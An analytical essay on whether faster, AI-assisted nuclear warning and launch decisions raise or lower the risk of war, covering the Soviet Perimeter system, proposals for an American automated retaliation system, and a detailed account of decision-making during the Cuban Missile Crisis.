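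Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave the same interviewer a different account, which appears in a study for the Pentagon, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. However, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several people interviewed for the study said the trigger had been deployed.

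A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that the government was neglecting a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He would have had little reason to complain if one already existed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the document and concludes that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, describes a fully automatic design that Soviet leaders abandoned for one that relied on three duty officers in a deep concrete bunker.

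This is probably the best reading of the evidence, although most of that evidence is old men's memories of secret work. It leaves open how much freedom the officers had, which Podvig says no outsider knows. If their instructions told them to launch whenever the conditions were met, they may have exercised little judgment of their own.

### Did Perimeter buy time?

Suppose Soviet radar reports a large attack 14 minutes before impact. Without a backup, leaders who want to be sure of retaliating have to decide in those 14 minutes, because they may not be alive afterwards. With Perimeter, they can send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, no warheads explode and the reserve post has no grounds to launch. If the attack is real and the leaders survive, they can decide with much better evidence. If they die, the reserve post can still retaliate.

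On this argument, Perimeter helped because it let leaders put off the decision until after the first explosions, though it didn't make detection or assessment any faster. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) argue in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that it gave Soviet leaders a chance to ride out a first strike and still be able to retaliate. Podvig similarly concludes that Soviet procedures as a whole let leaders wait for positive confirmation of an attack.

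The argument works only if enough missiles survive, as well as the order to launch them. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet engineers also strengthened missile silos so that a missile could launch after warheads had hit neighboring silos. By this account, the leadership could lose most of its land-based missiles and still retaliate, so it wasn't under pressure to use them at once.

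Some people in the Soviet system were less confident. Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders didn't trust their forces to ride out an attack and preferred to strike first if they saw one coming. Korobushin said he had mainly wanted a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Blair wrote that the Soviets adopted launch on warning as well as Perimeter, but Podvig thinks they avoided relying on launch on warning because their radars gave them too little time. Perimeter made waiting possible, but it is much less clear that Soviet leaders would have waited. No public evidence shows that a leader held back during a real alarm because of Perimeter.

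### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019, Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider something similar. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were causing "attack-time compression". Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until late in flight, and a RAND engineer they quoted thought that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They warned that a president could soon have no time to decide how to respond.

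They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and became more willing to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had approved in advance, and order it.

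The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it had failed many times, and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition as it can learn the board game Go. They said they mainly wanted the country to take the problem of shrinking decision time seriously, whichever solution it chose.

Their 2024 article described the system in more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before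 information moved forward. If they disagreed, people would step in.

The manual mode is easier to defend. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents don't take part in regular nuclear exercises, so they would face a real attack without practice. A choice made calmly in advance could be a useful reminder, as long as the president remained free to ignore it.

Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait because its reserve post would act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. In its automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's system could respond to incoming weapons before any had landed, which makes it an automated form of launch on warning. It would give up Perimeter's advantage of letting leaders wait, which weakens the comparison between the two systems.

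A faster decision might not save American missiles. RAND estimated that they need about seven minutes from the president's decision to reach high altitude. If that is right, even an instant decision would be too late for any missile six minutes from destruction. A fast system could still get an order out of Washington before a weapon arrived, but that is a reason to protect the means of giving orders, and it doesn't require a machine to choose the response.

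### False triggers, lost control and secrecy

The most obvious reply is that the machine could launch by mistake. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. That is when leaders would switch such a system on, and when fighting or sabotage might cut communications.

Lowther and McGiffin rely on redundancy. The warning system already checks infrared satellites against radar, and they would add algorithms with different weaknesses. Suppose three algorithms each wrongly report an attack in one case out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion cases. But if a shared cause, such as a flaw in their training data, fools all three once in ten thousand cases, they will be wrong together about 100,000 times as often. Adding a fourth algorithm with the same flaw would hardly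 help. The designers would also struggle to measure the shared error, because the United States has never faced a real missile attack to test against.

They also note that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, but redundant safety features have prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. This is only partly reassuring, because those features exist to stop a weapon from going off, while an automatic system has to be ready to fire at short notice.

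Political leaders would still lose control of the decision even if the warning were correct. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have taken it for an accident. An automatic system would need a rule for that case, written in peacetime by people who didn't know which crisis it would apply to. The system could not take account of an apology that had reached the president three minutes earlier. A human backup may not help much. The Independent's review of David E Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes fairly junior officers in a bunker with no outside communications and no chance to negotiate.

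Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the president would have chosen the response and decided when to switch on the automatic mode. The decision would then remain formally political, but the president would have to make it before knowing what had happened.

Secrecy creates a different problem. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it, so it deters nobody. Belyakov understood this, and his 1985 document called for the automatic system to come with "a notification to the adversary". But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain its command procedures to the United States. The American public learned about Perimeter only in 1993. A secret Perimeter could hardly deter an American president who didn't know about it, though it could still reassure Soviet leaders that they didn't have to launch early.

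Lowther and McGiffin avoid this mistake by having the president announce the switch to automatic. But the adversary could not inspect the software and might suspect a bluff. It would also know that a president who can switch the system on can probably switch it off, which makes the threat much less convincing than throwing away a steering wheel. Making the switch irreversible would strengthen the threat but remove the last chance to correct an error.

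### When nobody knows the odds

Johnson accepts that an automated threat could be more credible, but thinks AI would add so much uncertainty to a crisis that the risks would outweigh any bargaining advantage. An attacker might feed false data to a warning system or corrupt the data used to train it. A third party might fake an attack by someone else.

In Schelling's black box example, the box's owner accepts a 1 percent daily risk of war in the hope that the opponent will give way within a few days. If the real daily risk is 10 percent, the chance of war within ten days is 65 percent instead of about 10 percent. Neither side would have agreed to those odds, but neither knows what they are. A hacker might also change the odds during the standoff, and the danger might continue after the opponent had complied.

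Uncertainty could make leaders more careful, as in Schelling's remark about the canoe. Johnson doubts it would, because people in power tend to overestimate their control over events and see their opponents as more disciplined than they are. A leader who thinks this way may take too many risks with an automated system and then treat the other side's malfunction as a deliberate attack.

Johnson acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation of any kind. He also mentions, as a counterpoint, that a leader may find it easier to back down if the danger comes from machines that neither government fully controls, since doing so may look less like a loss of nerve.

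## The case that the effect depends on what is made faster

Some researchers doubt that speed has any single effect on the risk of nuclear war, because faster warning can give a leader more time to think, while faster missiles on both sides leave everyone less. They think the effect depends on which step of the decision cycle gets faster and how much the government fears losing its weapons.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave an early version of this view in *A Stable Nuclear Future*. They expected automation to help when it processed warning data or delivered orders reliably, and to do harm when it made a system harder to understand or encouraged its users to stop thinking.

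Speeding up even a single step can strengthen or weaken stability. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Their leaders found this easier to accept because automation reportedly let either country restore its whole arsenal's wartime targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly return to those targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a war. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a shorter launch procedure gives leaders more time to weigh unclear evidence but may remove safeguards.

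Faster assessment has a similar drawback. The Soviet warning system that raised a false alarm in 1983 displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to its operator, although it had detected only a flash. Displaying "flash" would have been less likely to cause automation bias, but the operator would have needed another step to interpret it. Software saves time in assessment partly by cutting the time people would have spent doubting the answer.

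### Why vulnerable states may take more risks

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the argument about fear in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep their options open, and that automating nuclear warning or launch threatens both goals. Designers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and an opponent might hack or deceive it. A government would need a strong reason to accept those risks, most likely fear that it could not retaliate after an enemy's first strike.

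Suppose two countries receive the same unclear warning. One has missile submarines at sea, so if it wrongly dismisses a real attack, it can still retaliate the next day. The other has a few dozen missiles at sites its rival knows about, and could lose them all by making the same mistake. The second country has more reason to want software that reports anything suspicious and a launch procedure with few delays. Horowitz therefore expects states with confidence in their second-strike capability to automate cautiously, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted to automate.

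The Chinese case gave this idea some early support. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, because China's warning systems were weak and American weapons could strike quickly. China was investing heavily in AI partly to recognise a disarming attack sooner.

Russia fits less neatly, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals yet announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its sense of weakness in conventional forces, and the 2019 paper adds Russia's fear of American missile defences. The Soviet leaders who approved Perimeter also had thousands of warheads, but feared that they would not live to order their use.

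So a state's confidence depends on more than the number of weapons it has. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a state automates something dangerous, an observer can always say afterwards that its leaders must have felt insecure. A fair test would need evidence of how secure they felt before they decided to automate.

### Three stages of trust

The danger also depends on whether people trust a technology as much as they should. Horowitz describes a simplified model with three stages, which he says some technologies don't follow.

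In the first stage, people expect too much. This stage is the most dangerous for early warning. A government that trusts its new software completely might employ fewer watch officers or none. Any who remain may accept an alarm that a more sceptical officer would have questioned. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it, which is a worry if senior officials have had only a short briefing.

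After accidents and disappointments, people may trust a new technology too little even as it improves. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loading rifles their soldiers knew over breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. A warning crew with similar distrust might ignore a good program that had correctly identified an alarm as false. The crew would then have less time to find the error by other means, so distrust of a machine can also raise the risk of an accidental war.

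In the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, operators have learned from experience to trust the software as much as its performance warrants. They know which kinds of error it makes and when to check it. Even then, Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a safeguard against automation bias.

It isn't clear how early warning would ever reach this stage. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but missile warning crews have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. They can learn how their software handles satellites, test launches and sunlight, but replacing the software often makes even that harder. Under its own rule, the Pentagon must adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Nuclear warning crews won't necessarily get each new model, but if they did, they would have to keep relearning what to trust.

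### Machines, politics and the decision to escalate

Another argument for the conditional view is that governments, not technologies, decide to escalate. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined three Cold War cases, which Grauer (2020) describes in *Article Review 137* as involving new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and technology for attacking command systems. Talmadge concluded that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and that the main pressures came from politics and strategy.

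MC 48, a NATO strategy from 1954, relied on massive nuclear retaliation. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, the technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary when NATO adopted the strategy. By the time the technology caught up, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If new weapons had been driving policy, the threats should have grown bolder as the weapons improved.

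Talmadge reached a similar preliminary conclusion in later work presented at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, and summarised in its *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2023). When new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually brought this about deliberately. On this view, launch on warning is a policy that a government chooses, and faster warning software doesn't oblige it to launch sooner.

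Technology still matters a good deal in this account, because if escalation sometimes needs both a political motive and a technical means, limiting the means can prevent it. Talmadge acknowledged that the evidence is thin, since nuclear escalation almost never happens and many of the technologies don't exist yet. Cold War cases may also be a poor guide to neighbouring rivals. South Asian Voices suggests that India's S-400 air-defence system and Arihant submarine could make Pakistan fear for its ability to retaliate, and that mistrust and a disputed border make such fears stronger than they were between Washington and Moscow. Kroenig similarly complains that studies of new technology too often ignore the political situation in which states acquire it.

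Peter W. Singer, who writes about the technology of war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that leaders will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. Armed forces also have little need for one, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

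Singer doesn't find this reassuring, because AI could still make people more likely to start a nuclear war. It could feed an arms race, mislead leaders about what is happening, or guide weapons that leave them less time to decide. A RAND researcher told the World Economic Forum that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers". NTI (2025) raised the concern that human control may be necessary but not sufficient if new technology makes the information people rely on less trustworthy. People who fear faster decisions could accept nearly all of this, since they mostly worry about what a hurried person will do.

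Singer also thinks that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate such decisions. Horowitz thinks they might automate anyway, because they often distrust their own officers. These claims are compatible, since a ruler could keep the decision and automate the part that officers now carry out. The launch would then be faster, and fewer people could refuse an order.

### Whether the leader gets the time

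Faster detection may not give leaders more time to decide, because other changes could cancel the gain. Suppose software identifies an incoming missile five minutes sooner, but the rival then builds a missile that stays hidden for twelve minutes longer. The leader then has seven minutes less than before.

Singer thinks boost-glide weapons are having this effect. A rocket launches them, and they glide and manoeuvre towards the target. They are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but by steering around sensors they can get much closer before anyone detects them. Singer estimates that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

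That is probably too pessimistic for a country with good infrared satellites, which could still detect the rocket's plume at launch. Its leaders would know something was coming, but they might not know where it was going and might have to wait longer for radar to confirm it. A country that relied on ground radar could lose most of its warning.

A supporter of faster detection can reply that without the software, the leader in the example would have lost all twelve minutes. Horowitz similarly argues that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" as missiles get quicker. But AI would then only partly remedy a problem that other weapons have caused, and leaders would have no more time than they had before.

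A government's own procedures can use up the rest of the time saved. Headquarters might add another briefing, ask for more options, or set an earlier launch time. Blair estimates that even with early-warning satellites, the president gets less than half of the minutes available for assessment and decision. In the war with Iran, US commanders used AI to strike more targets, not to spend longer on each one. That was a conventional campaign with different aims, but it shows how readily an organisation finds other uses for the time it saves.

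The best reply is that governments can decide how to use the time saved. They could require an extra check whenever new software shortened the assessment, or leave the launch procedure unchanged. The conditional view therefore needs a second condition, that someone ensures the time saved is not used to launch sooner. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks that much faster nuclear decisions, or less human involvement in launching, would probably bring more risk than benefit.

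### When AI can find the weapons

Horowitz's argument is reassuring only if the major nuclear powers stay confident that they can retaliate, and AI could take that confidence away. The image-recognition methods that detect an incoming missile can also help find a rival's missile launchers. So faster detection can be calming or alarming, depending on whether it is used to detect an attack or to find the forces a rival would need to retaliate.

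Shanahan considers constant AI-aided tracking of nuclear forces especially destabilising, more so if the country doing the tracking also automates its decisions or launches. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that armed forces can already follow and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles, by combining AI with drones, space sensors, computer vision and hacked phones. Bracken compares this to a car insurer's phone app, which records how customers drive and can tell a parent from a teenager at the wheel. The app shows how much software can infer from scattered data, but drivers install it in return for a discount, while a submarine crew tries to stay hidden. The comparison works better for officials, or for missile crews who carry phones.

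Horowitz doubts that tracking will be good enough for a disarming strike. The attacker has to find every launcher at about the same time, send the locations to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres away after twenty minutes. At sea, the attacker would need large numbers of quiet underwater drones and sensors with long-lasting batteries, and it would be hard to transmit their data through water.

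Destroying almost all of an opponent's launchers isn't enough to make a first strike safe. Suppose a country has 30 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 21 percent, and one or two would survive on average. If the chance for each launcher is 99 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74 percent. An attacker therefore needs to be nearly certain of destroying each launcher before a first strike looks safe, but at that level a small improvement makes a very large difference.

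These obstacles may deter the attacker without reassuring the defender, who can't see how well the other side's tracking works. A frightened government may still turn to launch on warning or predelegation. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains Horowitz's article, warns that such a government may also plan to strike first. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. Researchers in this field also tend to study technologies one at a time, as Grauer notes, whereas an attacker would combine better tracking with fast missiles and cyberattacks.

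### Facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of the argument between the three views is about facts. The case against speed is stronger if leaders in past crises used extra time to correct mistakes, and weaker if they made up their minds at once or used the time to prepare attacks. It also depends on whether operators caught false alarms through long thought or through a quick check that software could do just as well.

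The case for a fast response needs examples of an attacker who was deterred but would have attacked a slower opponent. The conditional view depends on people using the minutes they gain to question a machine, so whether it holds depends partly on how people and AI models behave under deadlines. A government will also want to know whether it can safely be slower than its rival. If it can't, it has little reason to wait, even when waiting would help both sides.

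## Did time to think keep the peace in October 1962?

The Cuban Missile Crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On October 22 he told the public about the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. People who worry about faster decision-making rely heavily on this crisis because Kennedy had six days to choose his response and would probably have chosen a more dangerous one on the first day.

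Kennedy secretly taped many meetings of his advisers, known as the ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), so the record is unusually good. The tapes also correct participants' memories. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found no trace in the October 27 transcript of the bitter arguments that several participants later described.

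### From an air strike to a blockade

In the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), a transcript of the first meeting on October 16, the photo analyst Arthur Lundahl points out a medium-range missile site. Before the meeting ended, Kennedy said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, leaving open how much else to bomb. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, write that the Pentagon then began studying a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, which made speed seem essential.

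Over the next two days the air strike began to look worse. Analysts found more sites, some for missiles with twice the range. Planners kept adding targets, because bombers that attacked the missiles would also have to deal with Cuban airfields and air defences. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred a blockade, which would give Khrushchev a chance to stop his ships before anyone killed a Soviet soldier. Late on October 18, President Kennedy dictated a private note that opinion had clearly switched during the day from a strike to a blockade.

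The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, did not switch. At a meeting with Kennedy on October 19, Gen. Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said a blockade would lead to war and compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

By October 20, the deadline McNamara had set was already passing. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the CIA reported that day that sixteen missiles were operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. McNamara conceded that a blockade would work slowly, cause political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weak. He still recommended it, partly because a sudden attack might provoke a Soviet response that led to general war. Kennedy agreed. The next day he again asked his generals what an air strike could achieve, and Gen. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs,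 told him it would destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles.

In a television interview broadcast on December 17 (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962), Kennedy said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as ...". He recalled that about fifteen people had taken part in the week's discussions and that they had often changed their minds.

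The note of October 18 shows that the change was real and that Kennedy noticed it at the time, although after winning he had reason to praise his own deliberations. Several members of Congress, who first saw the evidence on October 22, wanted stronger action, and Kennedy thought five days of studying the alternatives would have changed their minds. He may have been right, but the Joint Chiefs had most of those five days and still wanted to attack.

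In the same interview Kennedy mentioned the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961. He said his advisers had been unanimous then, and they had been wrong. The CIA had been planning that operation for about a year, so long preparation doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. In October 1962 the advisers disagreed, someone proposed a workable alternative, and the president was willing to abandon his first idea.

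### The week came from fast work, and it had a price

Kennedy had six days to think partly because others had worked quickly. The U-2 took its pictures on a Sunday, analysts identified the missiles on Monday, and the president knew on Tuesday morning. If the analysis had taken two weeks, he might not have learned about the missiles until most were ready to fire. The search had been slow, however. The CIA told Kennedy on October 20 that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between August 29 and October 14, because of bad weather and a wish not to provoke the new Soviet air defences. An earlier flight could have given him even more time.

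The crisis fits the conditional view well, including its warning that faster assessment can also serve an attack. On October 23, McNamara reported that the Air Force had received 25 sets of the latest pictures by ten the previous night, according to *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*, a transcript edited by Zelikow and May. "We were taking U-2 photographs one day and targeting them the next," he said.

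Secrecy also helped. Until October 22 neither the Soviet government nor the public knew that Kennedy had found the missiles, so he faced no Soviet reaction and no public demands for action. A government that learned of a threat from the evening news would have found it much harder to change its mind.

Meanwhile Soviet crews kept working. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record that the Joint Chiefs heard that day that the canvas was off the launchers, the missiles were on them, and a second round was ready to load. An attack then would have faced a more dangerous target than one ten days earlier. Anyone who thinks an early strike would have succeeded without a wider war can fairly say that deliberation missed the best opportunity.

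Kennedy worried about this himself and at one point turned down more time. On October 24, U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, proposed that the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba for two or three weeks and that the United States suspend the blockade while they negotiated. Khrushchev accepted at once. Kennedy wanted time for his own side to think, but he refused because, Welch and Blight explain, work on the missile sites would have continued during the pause.

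### The retaliation that Kennedy held back

On October 23, Kennedy and his advisers planned what to do if a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. McNamara expected word of a loss within fifteen minutes. About eight aircraft would be standing by and could destroy the missile site within two hours of the loss, so the government could announce both events almost together. Taylor doubted they could identify the right site, but didn't think it really mattered.

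Bundy's record of the meeting, the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), adds that Kennedy would make the final decision. McNamara could decide for him only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile action was very clear. This prepared response, which still required a human decision, was the closest thing in October 1962 to the preset responses that worry critics of automation.

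Four days later, on the morning of October 27, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Maj. Rudolf Anderson. Haste contributed to the decision to fire. The plane was about to leave Cuban airspace with its photographs, and the officers on duty couldn't reach their commander, Gen. Issa Pliyev, so two of his deputies gave the order themselves. The Soviet defence minister later reproached Pliyev's headquarters for acting too hastily.

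The Americans did not retaliate as planned. The Joint Chiefs heard just after two in the afternoon that the U-2 was 30 to 40 minutes overdue, and learned only around six that the Cubans had found the wreckage and the pilot's body. In the transcript published as *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), someone asks whether the Air Force can hit the site that night and is told that it is too late. McNamara and Taylor both wanted to hit it the next morning.

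According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Kennedy ordered reconnaissance planes to fly the next day without fighter escort. He put off deciding how to return fire until he knew whether the shooting had continued and how Moscow had answered his latest offer. Welch and Blight were struck by how soon he steered the conversation back to the American missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev now wanted removed in exchange for those in Cuba.

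Time to think was not the only reason for restraint that evening. Slow information and approaching darkness had already ruined the two-hour schedule, so Kennedy gave up little by holding back. Some of the opposition to a small strike also came from people who wanted a large one. LeMay argued that destroying a single site would invite retaliation for little gain, and the Army's chief of staff feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in reply. Both men wanted a major air attack by October 29. Kennedy had not ruled out force either. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), from nine that night, records him saying that the United States should destroy the air defence sites if the Soviets or Cubans fired on American planes the next day.

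Even so, the postponement mattered. If a machine had carried out the plan as soon as it confirmed the loss, American bombs would probably have killed a Soviet crew before 7:45 that evening, when Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to offer a settlement. Khrushchev might have accepted it anyway, since he was alarmed too, but he would have had to do so just after an American attack on his troops. If the president had been out of reach, the decision would have passed to McNamara, who favoured hitting the site, although Welch and Blight leave open whether he would have given the order.

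### A lost plane and a cornered submarine

On the same Saturday, another U-2, on a routine flight from Alaska to collect air samples, went off course near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters went up to protect it. Because of the nuclear alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The U-2 got away without a shot being fired. McNamara heard about it at 1:41 in the afternoon and hurried to tell the secretary of state. Khrushchev complained in his letter the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

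Time to deliberate helps only with dangers that people know about. Nobody in Washington cancelled such flights in the preceding eleven days, because apparently nobody at the top had thought of them.

The Americans also didn't know that B-59, a Soviet submarine they were hunting, carried a nuclear torpedo. The US military "did not have a clue", Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told reporters (Los Angeles Times, *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*). On October 27, destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal B-59 to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but Soviet submarine commanders later said the message never reached them.

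The best-known account of what happened on board comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and enraged by the explosions, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and helped calm him. Some retellings, including Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), add a vote among three officers on whether to fire, with Arkhipov casting the veto. In 2002 Blanton told journalists that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a line that appears in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

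Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk, his only known public one, published by the National Security Archive (2022). In it, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men with searchlights and fired their guns past the boat. Arkhipov said a captain in that position might have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. But within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that this was not an attack. He never mentioned a nuclear weapon directly, or anything he had done himself.

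Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a fuller account in 2012. He said Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo crew.

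Orlov and Ketov had not been on the tower, and neither had the two other officers who later supported this version. The historian Serhii Plokhy used the recollections of those two. According to Ross's summary of his findings, the submarine surfaced because its batteries were running low, not because Arkhipov had persuaded the captain, and what looked like gunfire from the plane was flares. It seems likely that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready and that Arkhipov calmed him down, but the vote is probably a legend.

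The delay that mattered here lasted a minute or two, and a blocked stairway caused part of it. If the captain's order had reached the torpedo instantly, there would have been no chance to take it back. But slow communication had also helped create the danger. Savitsky was out of touch with Moscow and couldn't find out whether there was a war, and the explanation of the American signals had been held up somewhere above him in the chain of command.

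### False warnings and a missile test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched military archives for accidents of this kind and published his findings in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He wanted to know whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they are careful enough. The crisis made him doubt that they can, because several of its worst moments came from measures meant to make the country safer.

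On the night of October 25, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was miswired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills, so they assumed war had started. They were already moving when Duluth reported the mistake, and an officer drove a car onto the runway, flashing its lights, to stop them.

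Before dawn on October 26, the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg in California on a test flight over the Pacific. The test had been scheduled before the crisis, but by the day of the launch the Air Force had begun fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles at the same base. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads and then heard of the launch could have mistaken the test for an attack.

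The false warning most relevant to worries about automated systems came on October 28. The Air Force had hurriedly turned a few radars towards Cuba because its main warning network faced north. According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a missile attack when a satellite came over the horizon from the direction of Cuba. They confused the two and reported a real missile heading for Tampa, Florida. Sagan writes that they expected it to land at 9:02 a.m. Commanders learned the warning was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

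Nobody resolved this false alarm by thinking it through. A missile from Cuba would arrive so soon that there was little to do but wait, and the United States could risk waiting because one warhead on Florida would not have destroyed its ability to retaliate. The radars were in place only because officers had rushed to gain a few minutes of warning. Without them, this false alarm would not have occurred, but the country would have had no warning of a real launch either. In later decades, warning systems produced more serious false alarms that showed more missiles.

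Kennedy and McNamara had already tried hard to apply the obvious remedy, better control from the top. Welch and Blight report in a footnote one of their failures, which McNamara learned about at a conference in 1987. When American nuclear forces went to their highest alert of the Cold War, Gen. Thomas Power sent the order uncoded so that the Soviets would be sure to hear it.

### Slow messages and the hotline

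On October 26, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter hinting that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about half a day to reach the White House from the American embassy in Moscow because people had to translate, encode, send and decode it. The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that it arrived in four sections.

The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, a news agency reported a different offer, which also required the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. The ExComm first suspected that the agency had misquoted the letter they already had. When the new offer proved genuine, they tried to guess what had happened in Moscow. One theory was that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, and another was that he had mistaken a hint from the Austrian foreign minister for an American signal. They were deciding whether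 to go to war and couldn't expect a same-day answer from Moscow to even a simple question.

The Soviet embassy in Washington also had slow communications with Moscow. Ambassador Dobrynin later recalled that when he had an urgent coded cable to send, he telephoned Western Union, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect it.

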